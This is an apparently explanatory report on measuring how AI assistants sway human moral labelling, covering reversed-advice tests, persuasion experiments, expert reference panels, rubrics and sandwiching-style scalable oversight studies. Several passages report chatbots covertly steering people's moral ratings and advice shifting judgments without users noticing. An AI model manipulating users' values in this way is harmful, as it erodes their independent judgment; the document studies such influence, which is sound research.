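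On the 86 items the researchers had not altered, the experts' average distance from the reference fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points, a gain of 0.14. However, the researcher who set the reference had consulted the AI's commentary, so experts who moved toward the AI could look more accurate for that reason alone. The gain was 0.05 to 0.10 against four references computed only from the experts' blind scores. Those references are biased the other way, because each expert's blind score helped form them and so looks closer to them than it should. Dong and colleagues also acknowledge that no group rated the videos twice without AI, so practice may explain some of the gain.

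### Is higher agreement independent evidence?

Krippendorff's alpha among the experts rose from 0.38 to 0.50. As Dong and colleagues point out, this rise doesn't depend on how they built the reference, because alpha doesn't use one. They conclude that it provides "independent evidence" that the AI helps experts reach more consistent judgments. But the rise isn't independent of the AI, because all 12 experts read the same AI scores and reasons.

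A small shared pull toward the AI's scores would be enough to produce the increase in agreement. The typical spread of scores on an item fell from 0.98 to 0.85 points. It would have fallen by that much if every expert had moved 13% of the way from their own score to the AI's, whether the AI was right or wrong. Alpha would also have risen, because the AI's scores broadly tracked the experts' own averages.

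The pattern of revisions also suggests a shared cause. Experts made roughly 163 revisions on the 80 correct items, and the paper reports that these fell on only 19% of the items, or about 15. Those 15 items had 180 ratings, so experts must have changed about nine in ten of them. Some of these changes may have been sound. In one biology video, the AI flagged that the narrator had placed DNA replication in the wrong phase of cell division, an error all 12 experts had missed.

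A study of moral labels could calculate agreement separately for cases with planted errors to find out how much of it comes from deference. Raters who converge on the label that the error supports are deferring.

### The reversed-advice test

Planted errors show whether raters check facts. The reversed-advice test shows how much their verdicts depend on which side the assistant takes. For each case, the researcher prepares one text arguing for "wrong" and one arguing for "acceptable", with every fact correct in both. Chance decides which one a rater sees, separately for each case, so that everyone reads some texts of each kind. The measure is

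pull of the advice = share labelling "wrong" when advised "wrong" − share labelling "wrong" when advised "acceptable"

In an invented example, raters label 62% of cases "wrong" when the assistant argues for "wrong" and 38% when it argues for "acceptable". The pull is the difference, 24 percentage points. It equals the share of labels that would follow the advice in both cases minus the share that would go against it in both. If no labels would go against the advice in both cases, about a quarter of the labels depend on which side the assistant was randomly assigned to argue.

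Labels from a group without advice show whether the two texts are equally influential. If 45% of that group's labels are "wrong", the argument for "wrong" moved labels by 17 points and the argument for "acceptable" moved them by 7. Raters may find it easier to condemn than to excuse, or the arguments for "wrong" may be better written. People who are not raters in the study should therefore rate the texts for persuasiveness before it begins.

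A careful rater can have a nonzero pull. Suppose Ben has thought only about Mira's money, and the assistant points out that Tom had to face his parents at the dinner table with no warning. If Ben was close to undecided, this new reason may properly change his verdict. If he had been randomly assigned the other text, he might have learned something in Mira's favour instead. Because each text is one-sided, two sensible people who read different texts can choose different labels.

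Reasonable movement should follow the reasons, which the researcher can check by varying them. These results are also invented:

| What the rater sees | "Wrong" when advised "wrong" | "Wrong" when advised "acceptable" | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| A verdict with no argument | 58% | 44% | 14 |
| A verdict with a weak argument | 60% | 43% | 17 |
| A verdict with a strong argument | 66% | 38% | 28 |

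Here the verdict alone moves labels by 14 points, adding a weak argument changes little, and adding a strong one doubles the shift to 28. Raters like these defer somewhat, but they also respond to the quality of an argument. If all three rows showed 28 points, the arguments would be adding nothing to the effect of the verdict.

The researcher can make a finer check if raters record their reasons before they see any help. If Ben had already written that Tom would be humiliated, reading the same point again should hardly move him. The pull should also be close to zero on clear cases, where one new consideration rarely changes the verdict. The researcher can also show each rater the opposite text. After reading both, raters who weigh reasons should give similar labels whichever text they read first.

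### Advice with and without reasons

The best-known reversed-advice experiments use trolley dilemmas, which are far more extreme than family quarrels about money. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked ChatGPT several times whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, and got some answers in favor and some against. They then showed each participant one of these answers, chosen at random, before asking for the participant's own judgment. When the dilemma involved pushing a stranger off a bridge, 63% approved of the sacrifice after reading an answer in favor and 25% after reading one against, a difference of 38 percentage points.

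Most participants didn't realise how much the advice had affected them. When asked afterwards, 80% said they would have given the same judgment without it. But the judgments participants said they would have made still differed depending on which advice they had read. A developer therefore can't measure influence by asking raters whether the assistant swayed them.

*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* repeated the bridge dilemma with 1,269 people and removed the argument from half of the advice texts. The table gives the share of participants who thought it right to push the stranger.

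| Source of the advice | Advised to push | Advised not to push | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with an argument | 70% | 27% | 43 |
| ChatGPT, verdict only | 77% | 23% | 54 |
| "Moral advisor", with an argument | 75% | 18% | 57 |
| "Moral advisor", verdict only | 78% | 19% | 59 |

ChatGPT's advice swayed participants 11 points less when it came with an argument than when it didn't. The margin of error on that difference is about 13 points, so the argument can't have increased the advice's influence by more than a few points. Participants found advice with an argument more plausible but were no more likely to follow it. The researchers suggest that people take any advice that relieves them of a hard choice and find reasons for it afterwards.

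These experiments show that many of the judgments carried little information about the people who made them. With a pull of 54 points, at least 54% of the verdicts would have followed the advice whichever verdict it favored. That is a serious loss of quality if the aim is to record raters' own values. The experiments can't show whether the advice made judgments better or worse, because they don't assume that either verdict is right.

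The size of the effect is uncertain, though. Both experiments kept only people who could recall the advice and its source, leaving 767 of 1,851 in the 2023 study. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) tested 1,814 people in Japan on four tasks, including two trolley dilemmas, using arguments matched for persuasiveness. Advice changed judgments about diverting the trolley with a switch but had no significant effect on the bridge dilemma. Ikeda appears to have kept everyone, including people who had barely read the advice, which would weaken the measured effect. The wording and population also differed from those in the other two experiments.

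Reasons mattered more in the experiment by Venerina and colleagues, described earlier, in which people judged dilemmas after hearing a simulated AI or a group of actors. In 12 of the 18 dilemmas, the AI or the actors gave answers meant to violate common moral norms. People conformed to the AI 0.80 standard deviations more when it gave reasons, which made its influence statistically indistinguishable from the actors'. Participants may have needed an explanation to take an AI seriously when it repeatedly gave odd answers. In interviews, some who heard only its verdicts attributed them to poor training.

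Participants answered aloud and also filled in a private form. In the group with the human majority, 56% of spoken answers differed from the private ones, compared with 2.6% for the AI with reasons and 0.8% for the AI without them. Venerina and colleagues conclude that the AI's reasons changed people's minds, whereas the human majority mostly changed what they were willing to say. That is plausible, but they didn't test people again later. They also didn't reverse the advice, so we don't know whether the AI would have been as persuasive defending conventional answers. The paper describes the scripted answers as following moral rules in one place and as favouring the best overall outcome in another, so it is hard to tell what values people were adopting, let alone whether their judgments improved.

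Together, the ChatGPT experiments are a reason to leave the verdict out of the assistant's text. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found that in fact-checking, evidence alone helped when the AI was right and did no harm when the AI was wrong. But considerations can also favor one side, so they need their own reversed-advice test.

### Influence that lasts

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) reversed the assistant's whole moral outlook. They randomly assigned 124 people to a chatbot that reasoned either from moral rules or from overall welfare. Each person discussed 20 dilemmas with the chatbot and then judged them. In half of the dilemmas a harmful act brought a greater benefit, and in the other half it did not. Comparing the two halves let the researchers estimate separately how strongly each person rejected harm on principle and how strongly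 they favoured good outcomes.

People moved toward the outlook their chatbot argued from. The two groups ended up 0.90 standard deviations apart on the rule-based measure and 0.98 apart on the welfare measure. When they judged the dilemmas alone two weeks later, the gaps were still 0.53 and 0.73. A second experiment with 274 people added a group without AI, and each chatbot again strengthened the outlook it argued from.

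The shift may have reached beyond the dilemmas. People who had talked to the rule-based chatbot scored higher on rule-based thinking, and through that change they were less inclined to vote for any of 11 proposed policies, on topics from vaccination to surveillance. This result is weaker than the main finding because it comes from a statistical model of indirect effects. In a labelling study, a rater who has spent weeks with an assistant may still carry its outlook into cases she labels alone, so she is a poor choice for the unassisted group.

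Both good and bad influence can cause lasting change. People may have understood an argument and kept it, or they may have picked up a habit of thinking from 20 one-sided conversations. Since each chatbot moved people in its own direction, at most one of the two groups can have moved closer to any single right balance between rules and outcomes.

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, report lasting effects from five-minute conversations. They asked 53 people to rate the immorality of eight wrongs, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, from 1 to 9. After four of the ratings, a chatbot tried to change the person's mind without saying so, and after the other four, a chatbot discussed something neutral, such as cats and dogs. When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to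 7.0, and was 6.8 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later, though this comparison had only 26 people.

The chatbot argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below, so its direction wasn't random and it always pushed toward the middle. Extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway when people answer again, an effect called regression to the mean. Teng and colleagues checked for this by also splitting the neutral conversations by whether the first rating was above or below 5. Those ratings hardly moved within the session, so the immediate effect looks real.

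The two-week effect is less certain because high ratings in the neutral condition had also fallen significantly by then, without any persuasion. The paper's overall index of persuasion doesn't correct for this. It counts every move toward the middle as positive in persuasive conversations, but rises and falls cancel out in neutral ones, so regression to the mean inflates the difference between them. Choosing the direction of persuasion at random would have avoided this.

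The study also doesn't show whether the new ratings were better than the old ones. The chatbot was instructed to steer people, but also to raise foreseeable harms, motives and alternatives. Some participants may therefore have judged more thoughtfully, even though the chatbot would have used the same methods to steer them the other way.

### False feedback about a rater's values

An assistant can also influence people by telling them what their own values are. In *Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Chan, Doyle and colleagues at Duke and the University of Maryland gave participants random feedback about their values and said it came from an AI. Participants then chose which of two patients should receive a kidney, always between one with a longer life expectancy and one with more dependents.

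In the first of three experiments, 91 people made ten choices, received the feedback and made the same choices again. The feedback had no detectable effect, perhaps because they had already settled on a rule. The second experiment had 322 people and gave the feedback before any choices. Those told that they cared more about life expectancy favoured it in 56% of choices, and those told that they cared more about dependents favoured it in 40%, a difference of 16 percentage points. The group without feedback favoured it in 45%, and neither feedback group's difference from this was statistically significant.

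In the third experiment, with 369 people, feedback from a supposed AI had an effect of only 3 points. The effect was 18 points when the same feedback was attributed to "expert psychologists", almost entirely because people who were told they valued life expectancy favoured it more. These results are weaker evidence of AI influence than the ChatGPT experiments, and they don't show which patients ought to have received the kidneys.

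But random feedback contains no information about the people who receive it, so any change it causes in their choices makes those choices reflect their values less accurately. A simple precaution in moral labelling is to stop the assistant from describing the rater. A remark such as "you clearly care about privacy" adds no information about Mira's case but could still change the label.

### Consent, debriefing and training data

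Both tests show raters text that the researcher has deliberately made misleading, so raters should consent in advance. The researcher can explain in the consent form that some of the assistant's statements may contain deliberate errors, that the assistant may argue for a randomly chosen side, and that raters will learn the details afterwards. This warning will make some raters more careful than they would be in ordinary work, so the study may overestimate how many errors they would normally catch. Comparisons between true and altered texts remain fair if everyone receives the same warning.

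A reversed-advice test can involve less deception, because the arguments for both sides can be honest. The researcher could tell one group of raters that a coin toss decided which side the assistant argued for. These raters have no reason to treat the assistant's verdict as evidence, but they can still learn from its arguments. If the advice shifts their labels much less than it shifts the labels of raters who don't know about the coin toss, much of its usual effect comes from trust in the assistant.

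*Tailored to you* paid every participant the full bonus regardless of their answers. A developer should likewise leave manipulated cases out of any score that affects a rater's pay or future work.

The debriefing should correct each error and show raters the argument they were randomly assigned not to see. Tamura and colleagues, who gave people AI arguments against their own first judgments, explained afterwards that the dilemmas had no correct answers, that they had prepared counterarguments for both sides, and that the AI had not found anyone's judgment to be mistaken. Teng and colleagues hid the chatbot's purpose and describe no debriefing, although they report that the chatbot's influence lasted for two weeks.

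Showing raters the other side may help undo the influence of the advice. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military dilemmas, advice from robots temporarily shifted people's choices, and people often moved back when they received alternative input. This may not always work, so a researcher can ask raters to label a few of the cases again after the debriefing to check whether the advice still affects their labels.

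Labels from either test must stay out of the training data. If a rater believes the false July deadline and therefore calls Mira's act "acceptable", a model trained on that label would learn from a judgment based on facts that aren't in the case. Random advice does similar damage because the labels then depend partly on a coin toss. The researcher should mark these labels when she collects them, store them separately, and have new raters label the same cases for ordinary use. The records of what raters read must also stay out of the training data. They show which false statements and one-sided arguments persuaded raters, so a developer who trained the assistant on them could make it better at misleading people.

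## Building a reference panel of experts or deliberating citizens

A reference panel judges the same cases as ordinary raters, but without the assistant and with more time, information or training. Researchers can compare the raters' labels with the panel's judgments to check whether raters weigh the considerations in a contested case well, which planted flaws and misleading advice can't test. The panel's verdicts still aren't an answer key, because its members can be wrong and often disagree.

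### Who should serve

Choosing moral philosophers assumes that training in moral argument improves judgments about particular cases. Clinical ethicists, who advise hospitals on difficult decisions about patients, have practised on real cases, but their skill may not carry over to a family dinner. A professional in a relevant field, such as a family mediator, knows what tends to happen after a disclosure like Mira's. That knowledge is useful if it outweighs any bias from the profession's habits and interests.

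Randomly chosen citizens make a useful reference panel because they resemble the population and have had time to learn about the cases and discuss them, so they don't need special insight. They suit a study whose labels are supposed to represent that population. The panel has to be large, though. If 60% of a population would call Mira's act "acceptable", the margin of error is about 28 percentage points for a random panel of 12 and about 10 points for a panel of 100.

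Expert panels rarely resemble the population. Of the 53 experts who wrote the scoring criteria for *MoReBench*, 74% were men and 55% came from the United States. A researcher who wants expert reasoning may accept that, but shouldn't present the result as what people in general think.

### The dispute over moral expertise

The philosopher Peter Singer defends moral expertise in *Writings on an Ethical Life* by describing what a moral judgment involves. A person has to gather information, select what is relevant, combine it with a basic moral position and guard against bias. Singer concludes that someone who knows moral concepts and arguments, and has plenty of time, should reach well-founded conclusions more often than someone who has neither. Even *Why moral philosophers are not and should not be moral experts* (2011) rejects the common objection that philosophers disagree too much to be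 experts.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that changing the order of hypothetical cases shifted philosophers' judgments about as much as those of two comparison groups. This suggests that training doesn't protect people from being swayed by irrelevant details. The order also affected the general principles that philosophers endorsed afterwards. Depending on the order, 62% or 46% of them accepted that harming someone as a means is worse than harming someone as a side effect.

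*Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) then tested expertise under more favorable conditions. The participants were 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. In one case, someone diverts a runaway boxcar so that it kills one person instead of five. On a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), participants rated this 3.2 on average when they saw it first and 4.2 when they had just read about someone pushing or dropping a person into the boxcar's path. The shift was about as large for philosophers as for the other participants.

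Wording mattered even more. Participants chose between a safe and a risky response to a disaster, described either by how many people would be saved or by how many would die. Among philosophers, 32% chose the risky response when the description was about people saved and 79% when it was about deaths. The figures for other participants were 43% and 83%. Half of all participants were told to consider other ways of describing the case and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They took roughly twice as long, but order and wording affected them just as much. Specialists in ethics and people who said they already had a stable opinion were no less affected. However, the order of the cases did not change philosophers' principles in the way it had in the 2012 study.

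In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann tested five framing effects and found that philosophers did slightly better than laypeople. Asking whether swimmers should be "saved" or a fisherman "killed" significantly changed only laypeople's answers. But a significant effect in one group and not in the other doesn't establish that the groups differ, and over all five effects the difference between them was not significant.

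These experiments are evidence against treating philosophers' quick verdicts as especially reliable. They are weaker evidence about everyday conflicts, or about what philosophers conclude after a long discussion, and they didn't test how well philosophers find and assess reasons. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite a 1991 study in which philosophy graduate students were much better at evaluating arguments and evidence than comparison groups that included schoolteachers. A researcher therefore has better grounds for relying on philosophers' reasons than on their verdicts. She should give each panel member the cases in a different random order, so that order effects partly cancel out instead of biasing the whole panel in the same direction.

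### Why people's ratings of advice can't replace a panel

It would be cheaper to ask people whether the assistant's moral advice is good. In several studies, people have rated AI advice at least as highly as an expert's. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) used 20 dilemmas from "The Ethicist", the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's New York Times column. The researchers gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as a model of style, then asked people whether GPT-4's advice or Appiah's was more useful, without telling them who had written which. People chose GPT-4's advice 57% of the time. Ethics scholars and clergy chose it 55.5% of the time, but only 11 of them made this comparison, so their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to three-quarters.

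*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared advice from the ethicist Kwame Anthony Appiah with advice from GPT-4o on 50 dilemmas. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, the 900 participants rated the model's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct, but their ratings of nuance did not differ significantly. The model used more moral and positive language, which could explain part of its advantage.

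Features unrelated to whether advice is right can affect these ratings. Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, found that the length of a justification and its typos affected how much people agreed with it. People also agreed less with text they believed an AI had written, regardless of who wrote it. In the main experiment by Meincke and colleagues, 46% of choices favoured Appiah's advice when the sources were hidden and 53% when they were shown, although the texts were the same.

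Even without these influences, ratings would measure only how good advice seems. ChatGPT's trolley advice, described earlier, persuaded people of opposite verdicts, so persuading people doesn't make a verdict correct. Using ratings as the standard would also be circular, because a study testing whether the assistant improves people's judgment can't assume that they judge its text well. The same caution applies to Kilov and colleagues' finding that several models outperformed non-experts on tidy vignettes, since 590 members of the public decided which answers were better.

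### Running the panel

The procedure has five steps:

1. Keep members away from the assistant and its text, and ask them not to consult other AI systems about the cases.
2. Have each member privately record a verdict, a confidence rating and reasons for every case.
3. Let the members discuss the cases.
4. Have each member privately record a second verdict, with reasons for any change.
5. Publish how many members gave each verdict before and after discussion, along with the reasons on each side.

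An experiment on group discussion suggests that the ban on AI should cover even a neutral chatbot. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026), 1,173 people discussed disputed US policies in groups of three. Before the discussion, some spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked questions and was told not to take sides. By the end of that conversation, 30% of them had changed their rating of the policy, compared with 23% of people who reflected in writing and 17% who watched an unrelated video. Li and colleagues found no sign that the chatbot steered people in one direction, and total opinion change after the group discussion was similar in all three conditions. But a panel whose members had prepared with a chatbot would no longer show what people conclude without one.

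Much of the change in panel members' views may happen before discussion begins. Li and colleagues cite research on citizens' juries in which attitudes moved more while people gathered information and reflected than during formal discussion. If the panel receives background material, such as expert testimony on family debts, the researcher should therefore also collect verdicts before members read it.

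Recording disagreement matters because a single verdict doesn't show how contested a case is. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, an early system that learned medical ethics from one ethicist's answers. The system required a definite answer to every training case, so it couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed.

Suppose six of nine panel members call Mira's act "acceptable" and three call it "wrong". Three of five unassisted raters answer "acceptable", and so do all five assisted raters. Assistance raises agreement with the panel's majority verdict from 60% to 100%, but it moves the raters' answers further from the panel's full distribution. Since 67% of the panel chose "acceptable", the gap grows from 7 percentage points to 33. One case with so few people proves little, but an average over 200 cases could show the same pattern. A developer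 who wants labels that represent a range of views would then reject the assistance, even though it improves agreement with the majority.

### Discussion quality and conformity

The Discourse Quality Index, which political scientists introduced in 2003, measures how well people deliberate. Coders score each relevant contribution on seven dimensions:

- participation
- how fully the speaker justifies a position
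- what kind of justification the speaker gives
- respect for the groups affected
- respect for other people's demands
- respect for counterarguments
- efforts to build consensus

In a discussion of Mira's case, "It was wrong" would score low. A higher-scoring comment might be "I see why the holiday worried her, but she had agreed to wait until Christmas, so she could have asked Tom about it first." This comment gives a reason, takes the opposing view seriously and suggests something both sides might accept.

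Li and colleagues replaced participation with engagement, to suit online chat, and had a language model score each message three times. They averaged the three scores on each dimension, added up the averages, and then averaged these totals over all the relevant messages in a group. Groups that had prepared with the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than groups that had watched the video. However, the same language model ran the chatbot and scored the discussions, so the scores may be biased towards a way of talking that the chatbot had encouraged. Comparisons with another model and with human checks of 108 messages reduce this worry but don't remove it.

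The Discourse Quality Index measures how people talk to one another, and the Deliberative Reason Index, described earlier, measures how well their conclusions fit their considerations. Neither shows that a verdict is sound. The Discourse Quality Index also gives credit for seeking consensus, so a member who politely holds out for a minority view may score lower than one who gives way. Researchers can use it to identify discussions in which members merely traded verdicts or treated one another with contempt, but a high score isn't a reason to ignore the dissenters.

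Discussion tends to bring opinions together. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the distance between the most extreme opinions in a group shrank in every condition, by an average of 0.37 to 0.56 points on a seven-point scale. Members may have exchanged good reasons or yielded to social pressure. In Venerina and colleagues' experiment, people who faced a human majority often said one thing aloud and wrote another in private, so panelists should give their verdicts privately in both rounds.

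Having several groups discuss the same cases separately is a better check for conformity than private voting, which can't detect when a confident speaker has changed what people sincerely believe. Suppose 15 members form three groups, and each group starts with three votes for "acceptable" and two for "wrong". If all three groups move to four votes to one in the same direction, the discussion probably brought out considerations that most people find convincing. If two groups end unanimously for "acceptable" and the third unanimously for "wrong", the result depends heavily on who was in each group. The researcher should then treat the panel as closer to three independent judgments than to 15.

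### How well could anyone match the panel?

If panel members disagree, a rater can't agree with all of them. To set a realistic target, the researcher compares each member with the rest. In the six-to-three split over Mira, each majority member agrees with five of the other eight (62.5%), and each minority member agrees with two (25%). The average across the panel is 50%. An outside rater who answers "acceptable" agrees with six of the nine members, or 67%, the highest possible score on this case.

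Averaged over all cases, these calculations give two benchmarks: a typical panel member's agreement with the panel, and the highest possible score. An assisted rater who reaches the first agrees with the panel about as much as its own members do. One who comes close to the second is unusually good at picking the majority's verdict, but that could be because the assistant predicts popular opinion.

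Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn this kind of comparison into a statistical test of whether a language model can replace a human annotator. The test needs at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items. For moral labels, a researcher can put an assisted rater in the model's place:

1. Leave out one panel member.
2. For each case, count how many of the remaining members the rater matches, and how many the left-out member matches.
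3. Calculate the share of cases on which the rater matches at least as many as the left-out member does. This is the rater's advantage. The member's advantage is the same calculation with the roles swapped, so ties count for both.
4. Test whether the rater's advantage is greater than the member's advantage minus ε, an allowance for the lower cost of using the rater.
5. Repeat this for every member, with a correction for running several tests. The rater passes if she wins against at least half of the members.

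Suppose that, across 100 cases, the rater matches more of the remaining members than the left-out member does in 20, fewer in 15, and the same number in 65. The rater's advantage is 0.85 and the member's is 0.80. If ε is 0.1, the rater has to beat 0.70, and the result is statistically significant before the correction (p is about 0.007). If ε is 0, the rater has to beat 0.80, and the result is not significant (p is about 0.20). The researcher should therefore choose ε before seeing the data and explain how much accuracy she would give up to save money.

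Passing means only that a rater is an acceptable substitute for a panel member. To learn whether the assistant helped, the researcher has to run the same comparison for unassisted raters. Calderon and colleagues suggest comparing models by their average advantage over all annotators, and this also works for comparing assisted and unassisted raters. Ties inflate this average because everyone agrees on clear cases, so results for contested cases should be reported separately. The comparison should also use individual raters, because the majority label of five people contains less random error than one panel member's label and would have an unfair advantage.

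When there are only two possible labels and the rater and the left-out member disagree, whichever of them sides with most of the remaining members wins that case. The test therefore favours majority opinion, and a thoughtful dissenter will do badly on it.

### Correcting for unreliability

Researchers can also correlate raters' labels with the panel's, using the share of people in each group who call a case "wrong". Random error in either group weakens this correlation. Careless slips by five raters, for example, make their shares a poorer match with the panel's even if the raters have the same underlying views. The standard correction, which the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904, is

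corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(rater reliability × panel reliability)

Reliability here is the correlation expected between the shares from two similar groups who judge the same cases independently. Suppose the panel's reliability is 0.70.

| | Unassisted | Assisted |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the panel | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Reliability of the raters | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Calculation | 0.50 / √(0.60 × 0.70) | 0.55 / √(0.80 × 0.70) |
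| Corrected correlation | 0.772 | 0.735 |

The raw correlation rises with assistance, but the corrected one falls. If assistance had only removed random error, the raw correlation would have risen to 0.50 × √(0.80 / 0.60), or about 0.58, but it reached only 0.55.

With 200 cases, the margin of error is about 0.10 on the raw unassisted correlation and about 0.16 on the corrected one. The fall in the corrected correlation from 0.772 to 0.735 could easily be chance, so it doesn't prove that assistance moved raters away from the panel. But the raw gain of 0.05 isn't evidence that raters' underlying judgments came closer to the panel's.

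Like the standard latent class model described earlier, the correction assumes that raters err independently, which is false when they share an AI text. The calculation treats any influence of the text as part of their settled view, so their reliability looks high.

To see how much this matters, the researcher can give two groups of raters different AI texts about the same cases. Suppose the correlation between these groups is only 0.65. Using 0.65 in place of 0.80 gives a corrected correlation of 0.815, which is higher than the unassisted figure. Both assisted figures can be right because they estimate different things. The 0.735 figure estimates how well an unlimited number of raters would match a perfectly reliable panel if they all read the same text for each case, while 0.815 estimates how well they would match it if they read many different texts. In this example, the assistant helps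 on average, but relying on one text per case removes the benefit.

Errors shared between raters and the panel inflate the raw correlation between their judgments. If panel members had read the assistant's text or prepared with a similar model, the same slant would influence both groups. Dividing by the reliabilities would then magnify the false agreement.

Two groups' ratings can also correlate highly when one group judges much more harshly than the other. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes research in which two models' ratings of 60 situations correlated highly with average ratings from 940 people, yet differed clearly from them in 52. Assisted raters could likewise rank the cases in the same order as the panel while calling far more of them "wrong". The researcher should report the average difference in the share of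 "wrong" verdicts alongside the correlation.

### Rubrics written by experts

Experts can list what a good answer should contain instead of giving verdicts. For *MoReBench*, they wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas, with at least 20 per dilemma. They weighted each criterion from +3 (critically important) to −3 (critically detrimental), and a second expert reviewed each list. A response scores 100 if it meets every positive criterion and no negative one, and 0 if it does the reverse.

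A short rubric for Mira's case might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Notes that Mira had agreed to wait until Christmas | +3 |
| Considers how the disclosure affected Tom | +2 |
| Considers whether the parents had a reason to know | +1 |
| Assumes without evidence that Tom never meant to repay | −2 |

Suppose Ana writes that Mira had agreed to wait, but that the parents could have helped. Ana meets the first and third criteria and avoids the last, so she earns 6 of the 8 available points (3 + 1 + 2), or 75%. She would get the same score whichever label she chose.

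Rubrics suit contested cases because people can agree whether a text mentions something even when they disagree about the verdict. Two experts who checked models' responses against the *MoReBench* criteria reached a kappa of 0.75. In a separate test, experts wrote high-quality arguments for opposite conclusions on 30 dilemmas. The two sets' average scores, 0.53 and 0.55, did not differ significantly, although a test of this size could miss a modest bias.

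The wording of the criteria greatly affects scores. Zhu and Lazar examined the 11,450 criteria for the 500 public dilemmas and judged that 44% broke *MoReBench*'s rule that a criterion should describe what most good answers include. Rewriting those criteria raised the average score of 13 models from 70.9 to 89.3. Language models identified and rewrote the faulty criteria, so the 44% figure isn't an independent expert judgment. The new criteria may also be too easy, since every model then scored between 84 and 92, including a small one with four billion parameters.

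The response format also affects the score. On 100 dilemmas, GPT-5.4's ordinary answers scored 68% against the experts' rubrics. When Zhu and Lazar asked the same model to write a rubric, it covered 88% of what the experts had listed. A brief reason on a labelling form will similarly leave out much of what a rater noticed. Both groups of raters should therefore list every consideration they think relevant, in the same format and with the same length limit. The limit is needed because longer answers have more chances to meet a criterion.

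Even with a length limit, assisted raters can also gain points by copying the assistant. If its text mentions Tom's humiliation, a rater can earn two points by repeating it. To test whether raters have learned to look for such points themselves, the researcher can give both groups a new case, such as the one about the colleague and the manager, and ask for their reasons without AI help. The researcher can have experts write the rubric for that case before anyone sees the assistant's output.

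## Comparing unassisted, assisted and expert raters

Once a panel has judged the cases, a researcher can compare unassisted raters, assisted raters and experts on the same cases. If the assistance helps, assisted raters' judgments should be closer to the experts' than unassisted raters' judgments are. AI researchers call this design sandwiching, because the AI system's ability is supposed to lie between the non-experts' and the experts'.

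*The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) proposed sandwiching as practice for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. In one example, software engineers train a model to write short programs by giving it feedback. People who can't program then try to train the model to the same standard. They might have an AI system explain technical terms, or split the problem into parts that many people can check. In another, people who speak only English or only French try to match the feedback of bilinguals on a translation model.

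A labelling study is simpler because nobody has to retrain a model. The researcher only tests whether AI assistance lets ordinary raters reproduce the judgments of people better placed to judge.

### Why the experts wait until the end

The non-experts in a sandwiching experiment stand in for everyone at a future time when AI systems outperform the best human experts and nobody can call in an expert. In the discussion of the proposal, Cotra therefore agreed with a reader that the training process should exclude experts and any data from them. If the experts' answers shape the tools, a good result may show only that the non-experts received those answers through the tools.

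*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) divides the work into two loops. In the inner loop, non-experts keep trying until they believe they have succeeded, and experts check the result only after that. In the outer loop, the researchers revise their method and start again. The aim is a method that works on the first attempt, without correction from experts.

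The same rule applies to a study of moral labels. Suppose a developer sees that assisted raters disagree with the panel about family debts, and adds a line on the subject to the assistant's instructions. The next comparison on those cases will look better, even if the assistant is no more useful on other subjects. The developer has to test the revised assistant on cases whose panel verdicts nobody on the project has seen.

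Experts can either grade what the non-experts produce or do the task themselves. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), non-experts try to get a model to produce what they have in mind, and an expert who took no part evaluates the output. For moral labels, having experts judge the cases themselves is safer, because reading reasons that raters wrote with the assistant's help could expose the experts to its arguments.

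### The first test

Bowman and colleagues ran the first experiment, using an error-prone chatbot with 52 billion parameters. One task was a set of multiple-choice exam questions, many of which required specialist knowledge. The other was a set of questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words, with a five-minute limit per question so that participants couldn't read the whole story. Five people worked on each task. They answered 100 questions with the chatbot's help and then a different 100 without it.

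| Correct answers | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Chatbot alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the chatbot | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People with the chatbot did better than either people or the chatbot alone. No experts took part. The expert figure for the exam is a guess at how a committee of specialists would do, and the one for the reading task comes from groups of people who had no time limit. The researchers also showed participants the correct answer after each question, which no one could do for moral labels. They left out one person from each group who had done far better than the others without help (84% and 89%), because the design needs participants who lack something the model can supply. Leaving these people out makes it harder to notice cases where the chatbot doesn't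 help.

Participants wrote in their notes that the chatbot was more useful for questions of fact than for questions of interpretation, such as what a story's message was. On interpretive questions, they found that it tended to invent details or make too much of weak hints, and it may do the same when assisting with moral labels. They also found that asking for a quotation from the story let them check its answers.

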